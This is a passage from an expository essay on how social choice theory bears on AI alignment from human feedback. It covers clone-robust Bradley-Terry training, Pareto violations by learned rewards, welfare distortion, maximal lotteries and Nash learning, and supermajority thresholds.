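Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard Bradley-Terry training has this weakness in general. Adding a near-copy of an existing response can substantially change the learned scores. They warn that such copies may enter a dataset by accident, or someone could add them to manipulate the result.

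Their remedy weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. Near-copies share a region, so they share its weight. In the example, if the three answers occupy regions of equal size, the three wordings of response 1 together count as much as response 2 alone, and the order 2 > 3 > 1 returns. Procaccia and colleagues proved that this weighting keeps the scores stable when someone adds a near-copy. In a test on answers to a single prompt, with language models as raters, copies changed the standard scores much more than the weighted ones.

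Halpern and colleagues observe that with this remedy the developer no longer has to find duplicates, but does have to choose how to measure the similarity between responses. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close on one measure and far apart on another.

### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

So far each response has had its own freely adjustable score. A real reward model must also score responses that no rater has seen, so it calculates every score from a shared set of parameters. Changing a parameter to fit one comparison changes the predictions for others, which could violate a second of Arrow's conditions.

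*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple version of this arrangement, in which each response has a fixed list of numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. A developer would get such a model by freezing a pretrained network and training only a final layer. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry training, along with a broad family of similar methods, can then violate the Pareto condition by ranking one response above another when every rater prefers the second. In the ordinary setting, where a rule may return any ranking, every standard voting rule satisfies this condition.

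Their counterexample starts with three responses, with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority of raters value the sum of the two features, so they rank the responses in that order. The minority dislike the first feature and do not care about the second, so they rank them in reverse. Because the raters split in the same proportions on every pair, the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. The only weighted sum that spaces these responses evenly uses the first feature and ignores the second.

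Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each response. Let the copy of the third response have the features (−ε, 2ε), where ε is a tiny positive number. Both groups prefer the copy to the original, the majority because its features add up to ε instead of 0, and the minority because its first feature is lower. But the learned reward depends almost entirely on the first feature, so it gives the copy a lower score than the original.

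The training gets this pair wrong because the pair hardly affects the loss. Two nearly identical responses get nearly identical scores, and the loss from comparing them is close to 0.69 whichever is ahead. The disputed comparisons between distant responses dominate the fit. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the published proof, but they add that correcting it leaves the theorem intact.)

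Using majority labels does not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues proved that any method that uses only which response the majority prefers and returns a weighted sum of features also violates the Pareto condition on some profile.

The failure can also occur with more flexible reward models. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows mathematically that it can occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and when it comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on its parameters.

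They also constructed a case with a single rater, where the only restriction is a cap on the overall size of the weights. The learned reward still reverses one of her preferences, because training uses the limited weights for the comparisons that reduce the loss most. Arrow's theorem cannot be the cause, because she has nobody to disagree with. With several raters, disagreement can have a similar effect to the cap, since large weights make the loss on disputed comparisons very high.

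These results are all existence proofs. For each fixed type of reward model, the researchers constructed a dataset on which it fails. The proofs don't show how often commercial reward models reverse unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy also note that large groups of raters seldom agree completely. They consider the Pareto condition more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A violation would then mean giving a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

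Researchers have proposed three kinds of repair:

- **Changing the rule.** Ge and colleagues fill the ranking from the top in Copeland order, and admit a response to a position only if some weighted sum of features can place it there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This satisfies the Pareto condition and follows the majorities whenever they form an ordering that a weighted sum can produce. It relies on the assumption that a weighted sum can also reproduce each rater's own ranking.
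- **Changing the data.** Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training for weighted sums but assume that the compared responses differ by equal distances and in every direction equally often. Under some further assumptions, this restores the Pareto condition, although the reward can still contradict majorities that form an ordering. Real datasets are unlikely to be so regular, but developers could move towards this ideal when they select comparisons.
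- **Adding corrections.** Nasipuri and colleagues allow each response a small individual adjustment on top of the weighted sum and look for the smallest adjustments that satisfy the conditions. Adjustments exist only for responses in the training data, so a second version of the method also reduces the errors of the weighted sum itself. On one real dataset, this weighted sum reversed 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than one from Bradley-Terry training.

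### What disclosure would have to include

These results support Mishra's demand that developers disclose their voting rules, but they also show that it is incomplete. Mishra observed in 2023 that developers such as OpenAI did not report voting rules in their system cards, the documents that accompany their models. He describes the choice of rule as private, which implies that each developer has chosen one. But An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, argue that many machine-learning systems combine people's preferences implicitly, without explicit scrutiny of the values involved. A developer may therefore have no rule to report because she has never thought of her loss function as one.

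Naming the rule would not be enough for an auditor either. Two developers could both truthfully report using Borda and, with the same hundred raters, get different rankings (2 > 3 > 1 and 3 > 2 > 1) because one of them sampled three wordings of response 1. The auditor would also need to know how the developer sampled and paired the responses, whether she merged conflicting labels, what form the reward model took and how strongly the policy was optimized for high scores.

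Releasing each rater's labels, with names removed, would be more useful than any description of the rule. An auditor could then count the unanimous and majority preferences that the reward model reverses. Nasipuri and colleagues could do this only because their dataset recorded individual raters' labels. The count requires several people to judge the same pair, which makes the data more expensive to collect.

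Developers could also report how much disagreement their data contains. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, without giving the model the instruction that applied to each comparison. When they trained it on each half separately, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for one half and 77% for the other. On the combined data the figure fell to 53%, a sign that the labels followed conflicting standards.

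Siththaranjan and colleagues tested ordinary reward models on pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful response higher in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness comparisons, but the second model judged helpfulness no better than chance. Judging each response by the low end of its estimated range cut the rate to 13% in the best version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The researchers already knew where the disagreement in this dataset came from. Among ordinary raters, disagreement may come from many sources at once, and the measure would show only how large it is.

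Publishing the rule may also encourage raters to misreport their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters already have an incentive to do this, as voters do under the Borda rule, and knowing the exact rule would make it easier to work out which false answers help. Users who rate a chatbot they depend on, or campaigners who want it to favour their side, would have more reason to try this than paid raters.

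## Using strength of preference, or lotteries, to reach a social choice

Plurality voting, the Borda rule and Bradley-Terry training all use which response each rater prefers but ignore how strongly she prefers it, and they all produce a winner or a ranking. A developer who wants one system for everyone could instead collect information about how strongly people hold their preferences, or she could give up on a ranking and have the system choose at random, with carefully set probabilities.

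In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer, Rachel Freedman and colleagues argue that social choice theory, despite its impossibility theorems, is well placed to help developers decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it. Using strength of preference and using lotteries both fit this approach.

### Adding up utilities

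Economists measure the strength of a preference with gambles. Take a voter from Mishra's bloc of 45, who ranks the responses 2 > 3 > 1. Suppose she is indifferent between getting response 3 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of response 2 and a 10% chance of response 1. If response 2 has a utility of 1 for her and response 1 a utility of 0, response 3 has a utility of 0.9. If she were indifferent when the gamble had only a 10% chance of response 2, response 3 would have a utility of 0.1.

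The table shows the total utility of each response in three populations. The populations all have the same rankings as Mishra's profile and differ only in how much each bloc likes its second choice.

| Utility of the second choice for the blocs of 30, 45 and 25 | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 42.5 | 60 | 47.5 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 32.5 | 48 | 65.5 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 52.5 | 48 | 29.5 |

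Each response wins in one of the populations, and in each population the totals form a full ordering. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to rules that use rankings alone.

Gambles, however, reveal only how one voter's utilities compare with each other. If we triple all of a voter's utilities, the new numbers describe the same choices just as well. Tripling them for the bloc of 25 in the first population raises response 3 from 47.5 to 97.5 and makes it the winner. Sen proved in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that Arrow's impossibility still holds if the social ranking must stay the same however we stretch or shift each person's scale. Adding up utilities therefore requires a judgment about how one person's unit compares with another's, as well as a measure of each person's strength of preference.

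People make such judgments all the time, though Arrow thought they made no sense. Most people would readily say that a patient who needs a kidney has more at stake than a reader who would like a shorter summary. Sen showed that even rough comparisons can settle some questions. Suppose we are confident only that nobody's unit is worth more than 1.4 times anyone else's. In the first population, response 2 then beats both others whatever the exact scales are, but the order of responses 1 and 3 remains open.

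Scoring everyone's options from 0 for their worst to 1 for their best, and treating the resulting units as equal, counts a mild preference between two fonts as heavily as a matter of life and death. It also makes the result depend on which options are available. If the developer withdraws response 3, every voter gives one of the remaining responses 1 and the other 0, and response 1 wins by 55 to 45 in all three populations, although response 2 was ahead of it in the first population before the withdrawal.

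### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding up utilities in 1955. He assumed that each individual judges risky prospects by their expected utility, that society does so too, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. From these assumptions he proved that social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues rely on this theorem to justify restricting their analysis to weighted sums. The idea of the proof is as follows:

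1. Society is indifferent whenever everyone is, so social utility can depend only on the list of individual utilities.
2. A coin toss between two prospects gives each person the average of her utilities from the two. Society also goes by expected utility, so it must value the coin toss at the average of its own two utilities.
3. The function that turns individual utilities into social utility must therefore turn averages into averages. Only weighted sums do this, apart from an added constant.

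If the population is fixed and every weight is positive, a weighted sum satisfies the Pareto condition. When everyone prefers A to B, each person adds more to A's total than to B's, so A ranks higher.

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utilities get. Doubling one person's weight has the same effect as doubling her utilities, so choosing the weights raises the same problem of comparing utilities between people. Harsanyi also assumed that society has a full ordering, because expected utility theory requires one. His theorem describes what such an ordering would look like, but it gives no reason for someone like Buchanan to accept that society has one.

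### When decisions change who exists

The Pareto argument for sums requires a fixed population. If a decision affects how many people will live, a sum can favour results that most people reject. For example, 10 billion people with a utility of 100 each have a total utility of 1 trillion, while 2 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a utility of 1 each, have a total of 2 trillion. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the claim that the second population is better the "repugnant conclusion". Ranking populations by average utility avoids this conclusion, but it can count against creating a happy person merely because she would be slightly less happy than average. Philosophers have since proved that no ranking of populations satisfies all of a short list of plausible conditions.

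Peter Eckersley applied these results to AI in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). He concluded that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not maximise an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. He proposed giving them uncertain objectives instead, such as a partial ordering or a set of full orderings with a probability attached to each.

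Unlike Arrow's argument, Eckersley's does not depend on disagreement. A single person who holds all the conflicting intuitions faces the problem, and so would a developer who knew everyone's utilities exactly. But the argument applies only where a system's choices affect who will exist. A system that advises on climate or public health policy over several generations may make such choices. A chatbot choosing between two summaries hardly ever does, so a developer could add up utilities for most of what a language model does without settling population ethics.

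### What comparisons reveal

RLHF usually relies on comparisons instead of gambles, so any information about strength has to come from the pattern of the raters' choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the stronger a rater's preference, the less often she picks the response she likes less. If the developer could show one rater the same pair many times and get a fresh judgment each time, it could infer the strength of her preference from how often she picked each response.

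Developers instead pool answers from many people who have each judged a few pairs. Halpern and colleagues explain why these pooled win rates do not show which response has the higher average utility. Suppose 32 raters out of 100 prefer A to B by five points of utility, and the other 68 prefer B to A by one point. The first group picks A 99% of the time and the second picks it 27% of the time, so A wins half of all comparisons. A would also win half if all 100 raters were indifferent, but here its total utility is 92 points higher than B's. The win rate does not reflect this lead because, under the formula, a preference five times as strong raises the chance of choosing the preferred response only from 73% to 99%.

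The formula also implicitly compares strength of preference between people, because it assumes that the same gap in utility produces the same rate of apparent mistakes in everyone. A careless rater with strong views will therefore look like someone with weak views, and her preferences will count for less.

### How much welfare a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much can be lost when this information is missing. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, and that each user compares responses according to her own Bradley-Terry formula. The formula multiplies the gap between the two responses' utilities by a number η (β in the paper), which sets how reliably she picks the response she likes better.

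The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the highest possible average utility.

Gölz and colleagues proved that some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

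(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

even with unlimited users. For the Borda rule, which standard reward models follow under ideal conditions, they could guarantee only the square of this number.

| η | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for the Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
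| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. With η = 5, suppose that 20 users out of 100 give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 80 give the special response 0 and every other response 0.1. Every response then wins about half of its comparisons with every other, so the special response can't be identified from the data. Its average utility is 0.2, and each other response averages 0.08. A method that can only guess will usually miss the special response, and when it does, it achieves only 40% of the possible average utility.

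The guarantees in the table get worse as users become more reliable, because users' mistakes are the only evidence of how strongly they feel. If users always pick the response they prefer, the comparisons contain only rankings. In this classical setting, the Borda rule's distortion is infinite.

Standard RLHF can do much worse than the table suggests once developers require the trained model to stay close to the original one. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, a, b and c. For nearly everyone, c has a utility of 1, a has a small positive utility and b has none, while a tiny minority values only b. Almost all the comparisons involve c, and because of the minority, b wins slightly more of these than a does. The reward model therefore scores b above a. But the original model almost never produces c, and the trained model has to stay too close to it to change that. Training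 can only shift probability between a and b, so it shifts it towards b. With η = 10, a minority of 2 users in 10,000 is enough to cause this, even though the average utility of a is about 500 times that of b.

This example depends on raters mostly judging a response the original model hardly ever writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the model itself. Their results are also worst cases, so they do not show how much utility a typical chatbot loses.

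*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a milder and more familiar example. ("Direct" here means training without a separate reward model, not alignment with an operator.) Three equally common types of user want a text summarised. The first type scores a long summary 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. The second scores a short summary 4, a medium one 1 and a long one 0. The third scores a medium summary 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each have a higher average score than medium ones, but the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons, so standard training favours it.

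Shirali and colleagues found the same effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from each group's answers. The Borda rule put the third of the four answers first, although each group ranked it second or third. The fourth answer, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. A modest change in which answers were compared also changed the Borda winner. The researchers chose this question as an illustration, but they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

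### Asking each person for more

If a developer knows which answers came from the same person, she can learn more from the same number of comparisons. Suppose each person compares A and B twice, and A wins half of all the comparisons. If everyone is indifferent, two answers from the same person will agree only by chance. If half the population strongly prefers A and half strongly prefers B, each person's two answers will nearly always agree. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each label with another from the same rater is enough to approximately correct standard training.

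*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) gets stronger results by assuming that a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's known features. One comparison per person is then enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Two comparisons per person are enough to learn the whole distribution of preferences in the population, and so is one if each person also grades how much better the preferred response is.

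The full distribution of utilities matters to anyone who cares about more than the average. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them favours the first response, as does a Rawlsian concern for the worst-off.

Without the assumption about features, such rules face another form of the problem of comparing people. Comparisons show only the differences between a person's utilities, so adding ten points to all of them would leave her choices unchanged but could change who counts as worst-off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for this reason, only weighted sums (plus a constant) rank responses the same way under every set of rewards that fits the data. The linear model avoids this problem by assuming, for convenience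 rather than from observation, that a response whose features are all zero has zero utility for everybody.

Halpern and colleagues mention that the time a rater takes to decide can also be evidence of how strong a preference is. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, recommend recording signs of intensity while collecting preferences. They want to use this information to improve on the cautious approach of following only unanimous preferences, which discards much of what people have revealed. But response times also depend on how fast someone reads, and people who know that strong feelings get extra weight have a reason to exaggerate them.

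A developer who cannot measure how strong each person's preferences are could still use general knowledge about preference strength. *Optimal Voting* (2026) shows that, with very many voters, the ranking-only rule with the highest expected welfare gives each option a fixed number of points for its place in each voter's ranking. The best number of points for each place depends on how much voters typically value their first choice, their second choice and so on. This guarantee applies to the average over many elections, so a small group with unusually strong preferences can still lose out in any particular election.

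### Setting limits on harm

Once the developer has estimated each person's preferences, she has to decide how to trade one person's gains against another's losses. Wojtowicz and colleagues provide a tool for this, which they call impact space. They too assume that utilities are weighted sums of features, and they measure a person's welfare relative to what that person would get if the system chose between each pair of options by tossing a coin.

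A system's impact is a list with one number for each feature, showing how far its choices push outcomes towards that feature on average. Suppose one of two responses is a unit longer and a unit more cautious than the other, and the system picks it 80% of the time. That is 30 percentage points more often than chance, so the impact is 0.3 on length and 0.3 on caution. A user who values length at 2 and caution at −1 gains 0.3 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and a user with the opposite values loses 0.3.

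Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the same few numbers, so finding the system with the highest total welfare is a standard optimisation problem. The developer can add constraints, such as a minimum level of welfare for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a minimum works like giving extra weight in the total to exactly those people who would otherwise fall below it.

The researchers tested the approach on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. The language model data, from the Community Alignment dataset, covered 2,387 annotators, and the researchers described the responses by 15 features. Both maximising total welfare and RLHF left some of these annotators worse off than coin tosses would have. Setting a minimum removed the harm below that level but reduced average welfare, more so as the minimum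 rose. A small number of people accounted for this reduction. This could happen if two people want exactly opposite things, because the only way to avoid harming either is to help neither, and everyone who agrees with one of them loses too.

In the kidney and food data, people disagreed mainly about how much various considerations matter. In the trolley problems and the language model data, some people also wanted more of what others wanted less of. Adding up preferences is easier to defend in the first situation, where people give up less when they compromise. In all four domains, though, the researchers inferred strength of preference from how consistently people chose, so their welfare figures depend on consistency meaning the same thing in everyone. The researchers also don't settle who should set the weights and minimums.

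### Choosing by lottery

A developer who does not trust any comparison of how strongly people hold their preferences can use a lottery instead of a ranking. The simplest lottery is a random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and picks her first choice. On Mishra's profile, it selects response 1 with probability 30%, response 2 with 45% and response 3 with 25%. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's answer matters only if she is drawn, and then she gets whatever she asked for. Arrow's condition against dictators does not apply, since nobody knows in advance who will decide.

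Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can at least approximately reproduce the average effects of a random dictatorship, without storing a separate model for each person. They also show that, under their assumptions, an RLHF model that follows the fitted probabilities has the same average effect on each person's welfare as answering each query by picking a rater at random and copying her choice.

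The weakness of a random dictatorship is that it ignores strength of preference. If one person in a hundred has a vital interest in an outcome and the others slightly prefer another, she gets her way only 1% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of welfare can be arbitrarily large, although it was limited on their four datasets.

A maximal lottery uses more information, because it takes into account every majority and its size. To compare two lotteries, draw one response from each and see how many more voters prefer the first response to the second. A lottery is maximal if, on average, it does not lose this comparison to any other lottery. In Mishra's profile, response 1 beats response 2 by a margin of 10 votes, 2 beats 3 by 50, and 3 beats 1 by 40. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of the three responses. To avoid losing to any single response, the lottery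 must satisfy three conditions:

- Against response 1: 40p₃ − 10p₂ ≥ 0, so p₂ is at most 4p₃.
- Against response 2: 10p₁ − 50p₃ ≥ 0, so p₁ is at least 5p₃.
- Against response 3: 50p₂ − 40p₁ ≥ 0, so p₁ is at most 1.25p₂.

The first and third conditions together imply that p₁ is at most 5p₃, and the second implies that it is at least 5p₃. So p₁ = 5p₃ and p₂ = 4p₃, which gives probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. These probabilities differ from the sizes of the blocs. Response 1 comes last under the Borda rule but gets the highest probability here because it beats the strong response 2.

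A majority would replace any single response in this profile with another, but no majority of this kind would replace the lottery. If one response beats all the others, as always happens with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the maximal lottery selects it with certainty. A response that everyone ranks below another gets zero probability. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change its total probability. If response 1 appears in three wordings and voters are indifferent between them, the three together still get 50%, whereas the Borda rule changed its winner.

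Maximal lotteries have their own instabilities, however. Halpern and colleagues warn that even nearly identical copies of an existing response can affect the result. Small changes of opinion can also have large effects. If four voters in the bloc of 25 move response 2 above response 1, the probability of response 1 is about 54%. If six do so, response 2 beats both of the others and the probability of response 1 drops to zero. Although the lottery avoids having to rank the responses, a third option can still affect the odds between the other two. If the developer withdraws response 3 from the original profile, the probability of response 1 rises from 50% to 100%.

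### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so these equations can't be solved directly. Nash learning from human feedback approximates the solution by having two policies compete. Both answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer. Training looks for a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can improve its chances by changing its behaviour alone. With a fixed list of responses and no other constraints, the equilibrium policy is the maximal lottery. In practice, developers train a model against versions of itself and, as in RLHF, penalise it for drifting from the original model. Unlike RLHF, the method uses win rates between pairs of responses instead of a single score for each response, so it can represent a majority cycle.

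Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user. The guarantee holds regardless of which pairs the raters compared and how closely the trained model must stay to the original, the conditions that caused RLHF to fail so badly. At the equilibrium, the policy wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including the unknown policy with the highest average utility. A policy with very low average utility could not do that, because the Bradley-Terry formula limits how far win rates can diverge from utilities.

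The guarantee is still weak when users choose reliably. It is about 39% of the highest achievable average utility with η = 5, and only 20% with η = 10. "Optimal" here means that no other method can guarantee more from the same data. A developer who collected better information about strength of preference might do better than any method that relies on single comparisons.

### Whether chance should settle moral disagreements

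In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a lottery to criticise Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose two patients have equal claims to a single kidney. Tossing a coin produces the same expected total utility as giving the kidney to the first patient, so Harsanyi's society must be indifferent between the two options. Most people would say the coin toss is fairer, because it gives both patients a chance.

That argument supports lotteries among people with equal claims to the same thing, but it is less convincing where people disagree about what is right. Suppose that Mishra's three responses are rival rules for allocating kidneys. If the system draws a rule at random for each case, two patients in identical circumstances may get different decisions. In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a similar arrangement, in which a legislature divided over abortion bans it only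 for women born in even years. Each side gets part of what it wants, but most people on both sides would object to the law because it treats like cases differently without a reason that anyone accepts.

The developer could avoid this by drawing one rule at random and applying it to everyone. Under the maximal lottery, response 3 would then have a 10% chance of being applied in every case, although 75 of the 100 voters prefer response 2 to response 3. Those 75 voters could reasonably ask why a random draw should bind them when they are the majority.

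The objection is much weaker when little is at stake and the system answers the same kind of question many times. If a million people ask for a poem about the sea, a lottery over styles simply produces variety. Halpern and colleagues note that sampling from several policies can counter trained models' tendency to repeat a small set of high-scoring answers. On a contested moral question, a chatbot can also present several answers and let the user choose, which an allocation system cannot do.

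## Aligning AI only with what society agrees on

Korinek and Balwit reject premise 3 and ask only that an AI system follow the partial ordering on which society generally agrees. They point out that people who disagree about many choices will still agree about many of the most important ones. A system violates social alignment when it picks an option that society generally agrees is worse than another available one.

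Their examples of what society agrees on are saving lives and not actively discriminating against minorities. They relax the standard from universal to "near-universal" agreement because a small fraction of people may reject even these. This lets society rank more pairs of options, but they don't say what percentage counts as near-universal. They regard rights as a common way for societies to express such agreement. Reddy adds another example, preventing human extinction, which he notes they don't explicitly mention.

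Agreement on a principle leaves many choices unsettled. Nearly everyone prefers to save more lives if nothing else changes, but a lower speed limit that saves lives also makes journeys longer, and people disagree about how much delay to accept for each life saved. Agreement on avoiding extinction holds across more trade-offs, because hardly anyone would accept extinction in exchange for another benefit. But an AI system chooses actions, and people who all want to avoid extinction may still disagree about which actions make it more likely.

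Korinek and Balwit also expect agreement to shrink as groups grow. If agreement must be unanimous, adding members to a group can break existing agreements but cannot create new ones. If near-universal agreement is enough, a large group may agree on a question that divides a smaller group within it. For example, a committee of ten may split six to four on a question that the surrounding population of 1,000 settles by 950 to 50.

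### From unanimity to a 70% threshold

Unanimous preferences always form a partial ordering. If everyone prefers A to B and B to C, each person's own ranking puts A above C, so everyone agrees on that pair too. But unanimity may rank nothing at all, as in Mishra's profile. Lowering the required share of voters adds rankings there:

| Share of voters required | Social rankings | Result |
|---|---|---|
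| 76% or more | None | Every pair is unranked |
| 71% to 75% | 2 > 3 | A partial ordering |
| 56% to 70% | 2 > 3 and 3 > 1 | No cycle, but not transitive |
| 51% to 55% | 2 > 3, 3 > 1 and 1 > 2 | A cycle |

With a 70% threshold, society ranks 2 above 3 and 3 above 1, so a transitive ordering would also rank 2 above 1. Only 45 voters want that ranking, and the other 55 rank 1 above 2. The developer can add the ranking against the wishes of a majority, or accept that the agreed rankings are not a partial ordering in Korinek and Balwit's sense.

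Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) makes the second course easier to defend. Bradley argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, so long as they meet a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency. For strict rankings like these, the condition simply rules out cycles. Bradley writes about individuals, but if rationality does not require one person's preferences to be transitive, it is hard to see why a society's should be.

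A cycle is a more serious problem because every option in it ranks below another. Without cycles, any finite set of options contains at least one that society ranks below no other. A search that starts at any option and keeps moving to a higher-ranked one will find it, because the search can never return to an earlier option and so must end. With a 55% threshold, Mishra's three responses form a cycle, so a system that has to choose among them violates social alignment whichever it picks.

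### How high the threshold must be

Suppose society ranks one option above another whenever at least a fixed share of voters prefer it. With m options, this rule is certain to avoid cycles only if the share exceeds (m − 1)/m. To prove it, we construct a cycle for any lower threshold:

1. Arrange the m options in a ring and divide the voters into m equal blocs.
2. Let each bloc start at a different option and rank the options in order round the ring. With three options, this gives the three rankings in Mishra's profile.
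3. Compare any option with the next one round the ring. Only the bloc that starts at the next option prefers it, so a share of (m − 1)/m of the voters prefer the earlier one.
4. If the threshold is (m − 1)/m or lower, society adopts all m of these rankings, and together they form a cycle.

Consider 100 voters split into ten equal blocs, which rank ten options in the same circular order but each start from a different option. For each option, 90 voters prefer it to the next one in the circle. A 90% threshold can therefore still produce a cycle, although each pairwise preference in it looks like an overwhelming consensus.

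Requiring agreement from 91 of the 100 voters prevents a cycle among the ten options. At most nine voters could then disagree with any one step, and a cycle would have at most ten steps, so at most 90 voters could disagree with any part of it. At least ten voters would have to hold the whole cyclic preference themselves, which is impossible because each voter's ranking is transitive. By the same reasoning, any threshold above (m − 1)/m prevents cycles among m options. For three options the limit is two-thirds, so a 70% threshold can fail to be transitive but cannot produce a cycle.

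Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proved that an option no other defeats is guaranteed if and only if the threshold exceeds this limit. He derived this from a result about continuous choices, such as setting several budgets at once. For those choices, under standard assumptions about people's preferences, the threshold must also exceed 90% when there are nine independent quantities to set.

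These numbers are discouraging for a general-purpose system. A thousand options require more than 99.9% agreement, and when there are at least as many options as voters, only unanimity is sure to avoid cycles. Holliday and Kelley (2021), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, call the threshold "impractically high" for many votes with more than a few alternatives. A similar problem affects every rule that avoids cycles and satisfies unrestricted domain, independence and the Pareto condition. Blair and Pollak (1982) proved that under any such rule, when options outnumber people, some individual can veto society's ranking of at least a certain share of pairs. That share approaches 100% as the number of options grows without limit.

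These results all concern the worst possible profile, and real voters seldom divide into equal blocs whose rankings form a cycle. Okumura (2023), in *Consistent Linear Orders for Supermajority Rules*, reports earlier findings that cycles become rare as the threshold rises, but also cites work by Craig Tovey showing that this happens because high thresholds leave so many pairs unranked. High thresholds can also keep unpopular options acceptable. Under a 70% threshold, an option that loses to every alternative by 60 votes to 40 remains acceptable, because no alternative has enough support to exclude it.

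### Why transitivity leads back to vetoes

Korinek and Balwit require a partial ordering, which must be transitive and not merely free of cycles. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, studied social rankings that must be transitive but need not be complete, while keeping Arrow's requirements of unrestricted domain, independence and Pareto. Under these conditions, there must be a fixed group whose unanimous strict preferences society adopts. Whenever two members of the group have opposite strict preferences over a pair of options, society leaves that pair unranked. Arrow's ban on dictators only requires the group to have more than one member.

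Mishra's profile shows how the group arises. Suppose the 55 voters in the blocs of 30 and 25 are a decisive group, and so are the 75 voters in the blocs of 30 and 45. Everyone in the first group prefers 1 to 2, and everyone in the second prefers 2 to 3. Society therefore ranks 1 above 2 and 2 above 3, and by transitivity 1 above 3. Only the bloc of 30, which belongs to both groups, prefers 1 to 3. The bloc of 30 is then decisive on every pair, by the reasoning in the proof of Arrow's theorem.

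The overlap of any two decisive groups is also decisive, so there is a smallest decisive group, which lies inside all the others. Society can never rank a pair against the strict preference of a member of this smallest group, because the people who overruled her would form a decisive group without her. The argument does not assume that society can compare every pair, so it still holds without completeness.

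Gibbard's oligarchies have the same structure, except that society is indifferent between the options that divide the group instead of leaving them unranked. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014), Gibbard calls such a group a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the right of any single deputy in the old Polish parliament to block its business. He judges the arrangement "vastly unsatisfactory" in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), which he wrote for a Harvard seminar decades before a journal published it.

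If the rule treats everyone equally, the privileged group must be the whole of society, so one dissenter is enough to leave a pair of options unranked. Therefore, no fixed threshold below unanimity, whether 70% or 99%, can guarantee a partial ordering once there are enough people and options. Korinek and Balwit move from universal to near-universal agreement, which requires giving up transitivity, unrestricted domain or independence, but they do not discuss which one they would give up.

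### Letting the required agreement vary

Holliday and Kelley would weaken independence. In their approach, society ranks one option above another only if its advantage over that option exceeds a standard. The advantage depends only on how people rank those two options, but the standard may depend on how they rank other options.

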